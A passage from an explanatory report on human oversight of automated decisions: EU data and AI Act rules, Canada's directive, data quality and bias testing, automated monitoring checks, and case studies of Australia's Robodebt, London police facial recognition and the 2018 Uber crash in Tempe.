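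The member states, which negotiate in the Council, moved away from the draft. The Council's first compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to the explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a second version in April kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, and still framed Article 22 as a right. It also added a clarification to the preamble that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made without automation.

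The clarification could matter a good deal to a bank. A loan officer can assess an application, so a strict reading of "necessary" makes it hard to justify an automated refusal under the contract exception. Under the clarification, the bank could still rely on the exception even if it could have used a loan officer, provided it met the other conditions. It would still have to provide human intervention if the applicant asked for it. The clarification would make little difference to the housing benefit agency, because it relies on a statute, not a contract.

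The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament start only when Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions adopt a final text, so an organisation that designs its oversight around the April wording takes a risk.

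### Canada starts from the stakes

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that help an official decide as well as systems that decide alone. A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels people must intervene at specific points in the process and a person must make the final decision.

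Under this approach, a department gains little from adding a token reviewer, because the system remains subject to the rules. How honestly the department answers the questionnaire matters more, since the levels depend largely on how serious the harm is, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. A department might rate the system at the second level, and let it suspend payments on its own, if it assumed that a suspended claimant would get the money back within two weeks. If it considered how a landlord would respond to a missed rent payment, it might choose the third level, which would require a human to decide the cleaner's claim.

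## Checking the data on which the decision rests

Even where the law requires a human reviewer to decide the cleaner's claim, the reviewer depends on the wage report. The report shows doubled income for March, which could come from two months' wages paid at once or from extra work that the cleaner did not declare. The entry looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer cannot tell which is true by reading it more carefully.

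Suppose that of 100 claims flagged for a doubled wage, 80 come from late payroll entries and 20 from undeclared work. A reviewer who sees only the wage report cannot tell which are which. Suspending all the claims would wrong 80 households, while clearing them all would miss 20 irregularities. To do better, the reviewer needs information that was not in the model's data, such as a payslip showing the dates of the work. Adding a second reviewer would not help if they saw only the same file.

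Ringing employers about 2,000 claims a month is slow, and the same payroll error can return the next month. Checking the data before the model uses them makes more sense. Article 10 of the AI Act and the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR are both relevant, but they cover different data. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the relevant definitions. Providers use training data to fit a model, validation data to tune it and testing data to evaluate it independently. Input data are the data the running system processes.

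Article 10 of the AI Act covers training, validation and testing data. It does not apply to the cleaner's March wage report, which is input data. Article 26 requires a deployer that controls its input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative, but data can meet that standard and still be incorrect. The GDPR already requires the wage report to be kept accurate.

### Source and purpose

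Under the amended text in the European Commission's online edition, *Article 10*, a provider's data governance must cover where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. This complements the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

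The data's original purpose also helps to show what the data cannot measure. A tax office mainly needs to know what an employer paid over the year, so November's overtime appearing in January may not matter to it, but this matters a great deal to a benefit office that assesses income month by month. Similarly, a population register contains the address a person gave, so a partner who moved out in spring may still be listed at the old address in autumn.

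For each field the model uses, the agency should write down who enters it, for what purpose, what period it covers and which law allows the agency to receive it. It is a bad sign if the team running the model can name the database but not the office that enters the data.

### Accuracy and age

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose at hand, so the same entry can be accurate for one use but not for another. The wage report, for example, correctly records what the cleaner's employer paid in March, but it is inaccurate as a measure of what the cleaner earned that month.

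Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's summary above the article leaves out "to the best extent possible". An agency that copied the summary into a contract would be demanding complete and error-free data, which no supplier can deliver.

A simple test is to compare 300 randomly chosen wage entries with payslips. If 12 are wrong, the error rate is 4 per cent. With one entry per household, that would mean about 4,000 wrong entries a month, twice the number of claims the model flags. The error rate is probably higher among flagged claims, because a model that flags unusual incomes will also flag incomes that look unusual only because they were recorded wrongly. The agency should therefore take a separate sample of flagged claims.

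Outdated data can also cause errors. A model trained on wages from before a large rise in the minimum wage may treat an ordinary income as suspiciously high. Each entry needs both the date of the event and the date someone recorded it, because late entries are otherwise hard to recognise. Corrections also have to reach every copy of the data. If the agency corrects the cleaner's wage in the claim file but not in the training set, it will train the next model on the wrong figure. The next section covers continuous checks on incoming data.

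### Representation of groups

Article 10(3) also requires data sets to be sufficiently representative and to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends to have the system used. Paragraph 4 requires them to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used. A system developed in a city of salaried office workers may therefore be unsuitable for a coastal area where people work only from May to September. The GDPR principle closest to these requirements is fairness.

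An average can easily hide errors affecting a group that the data represent badly. Suppose the agency tests its model on 10,000 legitimate claims, of which 300 come from people with several jobs. The model wrongly flags 97 of the other 9,700 claims (1 per cent) and 45 of the 300 (15 per cent). The overall rate is 142 in 10,000, or 1.4 per cent. The director could truthfully report that figure without knowing that the rate for people with several jobs, such as the cleaner, is more than ten times as high.

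The test also needs enough people from each group. With 45 false flags among 300 claims, the observed rate is 15 per cent and the true rate probably lies between about 11 and 19 per cent. With 3 among 20, the observed rate is the same, but the plausible range is about 3 to 38 per cent, too wide to support much of a conclusion. A provider can add claims from another data set, which Article 10 allows, provided they describe people in comparable circumstances.

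### What people do when they label and correct data

People enter the process long before a reviewer sees a flag. To train the model, someone must read old claim files and label each one "irregular" or "in order". Others clean the data by filling gaps, removing duplicates and deciding which records belong to the same person. A mistake in this earlier human loop can affect every later claim. Article 10(2) lists labelling, annotation, cleaning and updating among the operations that data governance must cover. A label such as "irregular" is also information about an identifiable person, so the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to it.

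Vague instructions can introduce bias. If the manual does not explain whether a form submitted late counts as irregular, a labeller may excuse a pensioner's delay but treat a young migrant's as an attempt to cheat. Labellers may also copy an earlier investigator's opinion from the file, or accept a label suggested by software. Even careful labelling cannot correct for past investigators' closer attention to foreign-born claimants, because the files those investigators never opened are still missing from the data.

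Correcting data carries similar risks. Officials sometimes enter 1 January as the birth date of people who arrived without papers. An employee removing duplicates may then merge the records of two refugees who share a name and that date, and the merged record will contain both people's wages.

Having two people label the same files without seeing each other's answers is a useful check, but their raw agreement can mislead. If each marks 10 per cent of files as irregular, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that allows for chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If the two people agree on 90 per cent of files, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, and they need clearer instructions.

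High agreement would not show that the labels are correct, because two people with the same prejudice will agree. The agency should also hide names and birthplaces where the task allows it, and have someone decide a sample of cases again from scratch, using evidence from employers. That last step is the most expensive, but it is the only one here that compares the labels with what happened.

### Proxies for protected traits

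The agency could delete country of birth from its model and still treat foreign-born claimants differently, because the number of years someone has been in the population register can act as a proxy, carrying much of the same information. Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The GDPR's fairness principle also supports doing this.

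An analyst can look for proxies by testing how well the remaining fields predict the trait. The analyst then compares false flags between groups and runs the model again without the suspect field. If the gap in false flags shrinks and the model still finds nearly as many real irregularities, there is little reason to keep the field.

It is often hard to decide whether a system should use a particular data field. Household size, for example, may be related to religion or ethnic origin, but it also determines how much housing benefit a family should receive. EU equality law allows a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Someone therefore has to judge whether the field has a proper role in assessing the claim, because a correlation is not enough to establish this.

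### Testing for discrimination with sensitive data

The agency must know which claimants are disabled to find out whether the model wrongly flags them more often than others. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows it to hold only the personal data it needs, and Article 9 generally prohibits processing special categories of data, including health, religion and ethnic origin. An agency that deletes all such data protects privacy but may be unable to detect discrimination. Sex and age are not special categories, so the agency can test for differences by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

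The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using special categories to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 gives the reason: deployers can cause bias too, and so can risk-scoring tools outside the high-risk category. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" standard and attaches six conditions:

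- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
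- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

In effect, the exception to data minimisation covers one purpose and ends when the work is over. The agency could have a small team link disability records to coded claim numbers and count the false flags in each group. The team would pass on only the totals, so neither the reviewers nor the model would receive information about who is disabled.

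Two of the conditions could be awkward in practice. The agency holds the disability records and the software company holds the model, but on a literal reading the agency may not send the company the records. The agency would have to run the test itself, using tools supplied by the company. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to check a year later whether the bias has returned, because the agency would have to assemble the data again and justify doing so.

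Article 4a permits deployers to test but explicitly does not oblige them to. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine data for bias. Recital 9 states that these providers should be able to use the new legal basis while they prepare, so they cannot cite the postponed deadline as a reason to wait. A deployer that does not test may comply with Article 4a and still be liable under equality law for discrimination it failed to notice.

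### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients on the basis of a faulty calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), under Catherine Holmes, investigated the scheme and made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, reprints the overview of the commission's report.

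For years, the Department of Human Services had compared tax records with recipients' declared income. It selected about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required employers to provide more detail. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

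Under Robodebt the department set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what recipients had declared, and the department wrote to recipients telling them to explain any difference online. If someone did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the period, often a whole year. It did the same if the recipient confirmed the total, which many people did without being warned of the consequences. If the average was more than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department claimed an overpayment and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

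The government expected the wider package to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through this matching. The savings depended on removing staff from the process. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. They asked people for details of their earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

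In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. The department nevertheless launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process. Some of these people had moved house and first heard of the debt from a collector. The software also failed to match some employers' names and counted the same earnings twice.

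Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". But that information could not show when people had earned their money.

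The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them, but the department corrected those cases and kept using averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady income over exactly the same period. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone that November.

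In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at no less than 1.763 billion dollars. The government had recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts, but this could not undo the harm. Beach refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. The government paid about 112 million dollars under a first settlement and agreed to a further 475 million, which the court approved in June 2026. Services Australia expects the first payments under the new settlement between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

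### The averaging fault in figures

Suppose a warehouse worker earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefits. The worker truthfully declares no income for the period on benefits. The employer correctly reports 26,000 dollars for the year. Dividing that total by 26 gives an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

To see how this could become a debt, suppose the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight. Recipients can earn 200 dollars without a reduction and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. On an income of 1,000 dollars, the worker's benefit would fall by half of 800 dollars, or 400 dollars.

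| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $200 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to 5,200 dollars, or 5,720 with a 10 per cent penalty. The worker owes nothing.

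Averaging also miscalculates real debts. If the worker had claimed the benefit all year and hidden the wages, the true overpayment would have been the full 600 dollars in each of the 13 working fortnights, or 7,800 dollars. Averaging would produce a debt of 400 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, or 10,400 dollars.

The error arose when the software turned a correct yearly total of 26,000 dollars into fortnightly earnings, so comparing the total with the employer's books would not have caught it. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that each such change of state raises new questions about accuracy and provenance. A check on source and purpose would have caught the error before the first letter went out, because the employer's figure could cover a whole year, while benefits depended by law on fortnightly earnings. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission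 also saw a serious question about whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the data for matching.

Article 10(2) of the AI Act would require a provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure. Here the assumption was that each person earns the same amount every fortnight, which few people who had dealt with casual workers would have accepted. A sample of old files with payslips would have shown numerically that it was wrong. The Act probably would not cover such a scheme in Europe, because dividing annual income by 26 hardly meets its definition of an AI system, which must infer how to produce its outputs. The GDPR's accuracy principle would apply either way.

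A reviewer shown only the averaged figure could not have caught the error. The screen would show "declared: $0; earned: $1,000" for each benefit fortnight, just as it would for someone who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year, claimed benefits in the second half and concealed the wages. That person really would owe $5,200. A reviewer who saw all 26 fortnights might wonder why the pay never varied, but would still need payslips or an answer from the employer to tell the two people apart.

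The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that a welfare system alert a person when income records conflict with declared income. Robodebt treated such a conflict as grounds for a debt unless the recipient could explain it. Handing such cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can obtain new evidence, as the department's compliance officers did before 2015.

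## Adding sensors and automated checks

The housing benefit agency's ten reviewers don't have time to ring an employer about each of the 2,000 claims the model flags every month. A program could compare the pay dates in all of them within minutes.

Automated checks of this kind measure a signal, compare it with a threshold someone has chosen, and trigger an action when the signal crosses it. A program can seldom measure a violation of a right, so the check has to use a proxy, and a person still has to judge what the proxy means for the right.

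| Right | What a check can measure | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The share of legitimate claims that the model flags in each group | Whether a legitimate aim justifies the difference |
| Good administration | Whether a letter with reasons went out 14 days before the suspension | Whether the claimant could understand the reasons and answer them |
| Protection of personal data | Whether an employee opened a file without having a case to work on | Whether the agency needs the data at all |
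| Effective remedy | How many days an appeal has been waiting | Whether winning would still help the household |

The agency could pass every check in the middle column and still violate the right.

### Validating inputs

The simplest check tests a record before the model uses it. The pay-period check that would have protected the cleaner counts how many pay periods a month's wages cover. If there is more than one, the software holds any flag and sends the employer a request for the dates of the work. The probe on the whole wage feed could block new flags when fewer than 98 per cent of the usual number of reports arrive.

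Both checks miss errors that look normal. If the feed usually contains 100,000 reports, the probe tolerates up to 2,000 missing ones. If an employer credits the cleaner with a colleague's hours, the report still passes because it has one pay period and a plausible amount. In a guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes a faulty device that mismeasures a patient's blood, causing an AI system to propose the wrong dose of insulin. A range check would catch an impossible blood sugar value but not a sensor that reads a fifth too high, because many patients have such values.

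### Detecting drift

A drift check compares current data with the training data. One common measure is the population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores. An analyst sorts claimants into categories and calculates each category's share of the current data and of the training data. The analyst then multiplies each category's change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its current share to its training share, and adds up the results. By convention, a total below 0.1 means little change, and a total above 0.25 means a large change that should prompt a review of the model.

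These thresholds can be far too lax for a small group. Suppose people with several jobs made up 3 per cent of the training data and now make up 6 per cent of claimants. The index is 0.03 × ln(0.06/0.03) − 0.03 × ln(0.94/0.97), or about 0.02, so no alarm goes off. But if the model still wrongly flags 15 per cent of these people, the number wrongly flagged rises from about 450 a month to about 900. The agency would do better to set a separate limit for any group it knows the model handles badly.

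Comparing inputs also fails to detect a change in what the inputs mean. If parliament raises the income limit for housing benefit in July, wages look the same as in June and the index stays near zero, but the model still flags incomes just above the old limit as suspicious. The agency would notice this only from outcomes, such as a jump in the share of flags that reviewers clear. Some drift is also harmless, such as the change in earnings when seasonal work on the coast starts each May, and staff will soon ignore an alarm that this triggers every year.

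### Declining to decide

A model can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is too low. The agency's model cannot do this, because it flags the 2,000 highest-scoring claims whether or not that many look suspicious. To let it abstain, the agency would have to replace this quota with score thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system might flag claims above 0.9, clear those below 0.6 and mark the rest as undetermined. Households in the middle band would keep their payments while an employee asked for a payslip. How many errors this prevents depends on who handles the undetermined claims, which the next section discusses.

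The limits are useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the model is right. Of 200 claims with scores around 0.9, about 180 should be irregular. If only 120 are, the model is overconfident and the agency needs to correct the scores before relying on them.

The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will automatically refer unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may still decide the case unless someone has built in a way to refer it. Abstention also doesn't catch mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. The cleaner's claim could well score 0.95, because two months' wages paid in one month look just like undeclared work.

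### Comparing error rates between groups

The agency's test on 10,000 claims showed who suffered false flags at one point in time. Automated fairness monitoring repeats the comparison, perhaps every month. It could divide the false flag rate among women by the rate among men and raise an alarm if the result exceeds 1.25. The agency would then stop acting on new flags until an analyst had found the cause. Such monitoring is easier for sex and age than for health or ethnic origin because of the deletion duty in Article 4a of the AI Act.

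The agency learns that a flag was false only if someone clears it. If reviewers wrongly confirm more flags against foreign-born claimants than against others, those mistakes count as correct flags, and the measured gap between the groups shrinks. Alarms can also occur by chance. If the agency makes 20 comparisons a month, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it should expect about one false alarm a month even if the model treats every group alike.

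The agency must also choose which errors to compare. Essex Police have used live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports that, at one setting, the rate of correct identifications ranged from 94 per cent for Black men to 86 per cent for white men, so the software was more likely to miss a white man on the list. These figures do not measure how often it mistakes an innocent man for someone on the list, which matters more to most passers-by.

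The force paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A person has to decide whether an eight-point gap calculated by software is acceptable.

### Logging under Article 12

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. AESIA notes that a European standard covering logging, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025.

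For each flag, the agency could record in a log the versions of the wage report and the model, the score, when a reviewer opened the file and what the reviewer did. The log has no effect until a person or a program reads it. A simple rule could alert a manager whenever a suspension takes effect on a file that no reviewer has opened, but the log cannot show whether a reviewer who opened a file thought about it.

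The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but an appeal at the agency can take eight. If the agency deleted its logs after six months, the record of the cleaner's suspension could be gone before the tribunal needed it.

### Holding or stopping a decision

These checks help the cleaner only if they can delay the suspension. The agency can delay one suspension, delay all those on the month's list or stop the model. Suppose 0.5 per cent of wage reports normally fail the pay-period check. One failure would delay the suspension of that claim, while a failure rate above 2 per cent would delay the whole list, because it suggests a fault in the feed. The agency would name an employee in advance to decide when to restart.

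While the model is stopped, continued payment protects only people who already receive housing benefit. New applicants have no payment to continue, so they could lose a tenancy during a two-week stop. The agency must also decide what happens if the check crashes. If flags then go through unchecked, people lose the protection, perhaps without anyone noticing. Stopping the model also leaves earlier suspensions in place, and a check cannot hold decisions whose errors it misses.

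### Shared faults and too many alerts

Suppose the model produces 1,000 false flags and a second program catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 100. This assumes that the program and the model fail for different reasons. If 600 of the false flags come from errors in the wage feed, and the program relies on the same feed, it may catch none of the 600. It would also miss 40 of the other 400, leaving 640 false flags. The agency should therefore ask which data, supplier and assumptions each check shares with the main system. A payslip from the claimant is probably a better check than a second model trained on the same files.

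Even an independent check can produce more alerts than people can handle. If 4,000 of the agency's 100,000 wage entries are wrong and a check catches 90 per cent of them, it raises 3,600 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 96,000 entries, it adds 960 false alerts. Ten reviewers who already have 2,000 flags to check would receive another 4,560 alerts a month.

The agency could run the check only on flagged claims, which would limit the alerts to 2,000 but leave errors in the other files. It could also raise the threshold to reduce alerts, but the check would then miss more errors. If staff close alerts within seconds or divert them to a folder nobody reads, the check has probably stopped protecting anyone.

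### When the sensor intrudes on privacy

Some checks need information that the agency would not otherwise have, and collecting it can itself interfere with a right. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter allows such interference only if a law provides for it and it leaves the essence of the right intact. The interference must also be necessary and proportionate, and must genuinely serve the general interest or protect the rights of others.

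The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar test. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) explains that an interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a pressing social need, a proportionate measure, and relevant and sufficient reasons.

If the agency wanted electricity readings from every claimant to find couples who falsely claim to live apart, it would need a statute that allows this. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the readings must also help achieve it, and a single parent with a tumble dryer may use as much electricity as a couple. The agency must then consider less intrusive methods, such as asking for a tenancy agreement only where it already has a specific reason for doubt.

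If the readings passed those tests, the agency would still have to weigh the benefit against the intrusion. To find 50 undeclared partners, it would learn when 99,950 other households sleep, cook and go on holiday. By contrast, the probe that counts wage reports is easy to justify because it collects no new information about anyone.

### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police carried out ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six. A camera filmed passers-by, and software scored how closely each face matched the images on a watchlist. A score of at least 0.55 raised an alert. An officer in a control room then compared the two images and decided, on the balance of probability, whether they showed the same person. If the officer thought they did, colleagues on the street received a description by radio,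 stopped the person and checked their identity.

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts the researchers could analyse and acted on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Only eight of the 22 were the people the software had identified, so 14 stops, or 64 per cent, were mistakes. The officers filtered out many doubtful matches, but none until midway through the third observed deployment. Briefings emphasised human judgement, but at one of them an officer described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

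Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene". Control-room officers sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the images, and each time this led to an attempt to stop the person. At the last deployment, street officers had handheld devices that showed them the alerts and possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. They never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but often overruled a decision not to. They decided on at least five stops themselves, two of which were correct. A second reviewer who only changes a "no" to a "yes" may catch more wanted people, but gives everyone else no extra protection.

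The scores that Fussey and Murray published for the 37 alerts in Soho and Romford show how much the threshold mattered. A threshold of 0.61 would have left seven alerts, six correct and one that officers rejected. It would have prevented all nine mistaken stops at those sites but missed two of the eight correct matches. Because this threshold was chosen afterwards to fit so few cases, it would probably do less well on another day.

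Officers stopped one person whom the software had identified correctly but who was no longer wanted. The courts had already dealt with the case, but the watchlist was out of date, and no threshold would have prevented that error.

The technology now produces far fewer false alerts. In the 12 months to September 2025, the Met scanned more than 3 million faces and had ten false alerts, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. In Croydon, south London, fixed cameras scanned 470,000 faces between October 2025 and March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert there.

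The officers may have contributed little to the improvement. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports eight false identifications, four of which led to a police check. In the trials, officers rejected 16 of the 30 alerts that were wrong or that they judged to be wrong. In both cases officers failed to reject about half of the false alerts, although these numbers are too small to prove much.

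In 2024, the system mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Thompson says his bank cards and passport did not convince them. Comparing the faces again was a weak check, since brothers may look alike to officers as well as to software. The passport was independent evidence, and the officers should have given it more weight than the match.

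Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, partly because no law explicitly authorised them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, whose policy left officers too much discretion. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later challenged the policy the Met adopted in September 2024.

Thompson and Carlo lost their challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial-recognition policy in April 2026 (Holgate and Farbey, 2026, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*). The two High Court judges found adequate limits on where the police could use the technology and whom they could look for, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. The judges also said they had heard no developed challenge on discrimination.

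Thompson said he would appeal. The Met has paid him a settlement, and the government plans to put a legal framework before Parliament, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*.

The court had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions open. One is surely proportionality, because a force can follow a clear policy and still scan a particular crowd without sufficient need. A low error rate does not settle proportionality either, since the cameras process the faces of millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

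### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. She was on the loop, because the car would carry on if she did nothing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

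| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | The car continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | The car continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
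| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, still in the car's path | An alarm sounded as the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, 4.4 seconds passed between the first detection and the emergency response.

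Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator received no warning when the second began. When the second ended, the software could brake hard only if this would still prevent a collision, and by then it was too late to prevent one. Uber had not allowed it to do so merely to reduce the force of the impact.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's set-up disabled this system whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. This removed a check that did not depend on how Uber's software classified objects. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17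 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The company relied on the operator instead. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet, a task that a second employee in the car had done until autumn 2017.

On the night of the crash, the operator's phone account was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

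The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, and noted that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, especially ones that seldom fail. A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking, but supervisors rarely watched the footage.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had removed the one-second suppression, and its software now kept track of a person's earlier positions when their classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show whether it could safely have removed the suppression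 at 45 mph, the limit before the crash.

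## Choosing where the person acts and which cases they see

Uber expected the operator in Tempe to notice an error and correct it within seconds. The benefit agency has more options, because a suspension can usually wait a few days. It can have a person approve every decision, review only the claims the model flags, watch the system and intervene, check a sample afterwards, or reconsider a decision when a household appeals.

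To compare these arrangements, suppose the agency drops its quota of 2,000 flags and lets the model flag every claim above a set score. Of the 100,000 claims a month, 2 per cent (2,000) are irregular. The model flags 80 per cent of these (1,600) and misses 400. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 98,000 (4,900). That makes 6,500 flags, about three-quarters of them false. A reviewer takes 20 minutes to read each file.

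The last three rows of the table also assume one full-time watcher who works 140 hours a month, a random sample of 1,000 claims, and one-hour appeals from one in ten of the wrongly flagged households.

| Arrangement | Speed | Staff time a month | Errors it can stop | Errors it never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | Every household waits for a reviewer | 33,300 hours | False flags and missed irregularities | Errors that do not show in the file |
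| Review flagged cases | Only flagged households wait | 2,170 hours | False flags | The 400 irregular claims the model missed |
| Watch and intervene | Decisions take effect unless the watcher steps in | 140 hours | Breakdowns, such as flags tripling overnight | Single errors that look normal |
| Sample afterwards | No delay, but corrections come weeks later | 330 hours | Repeats of the same error in later months | Most single errors, since 99 per cent of claims are outside the sample |
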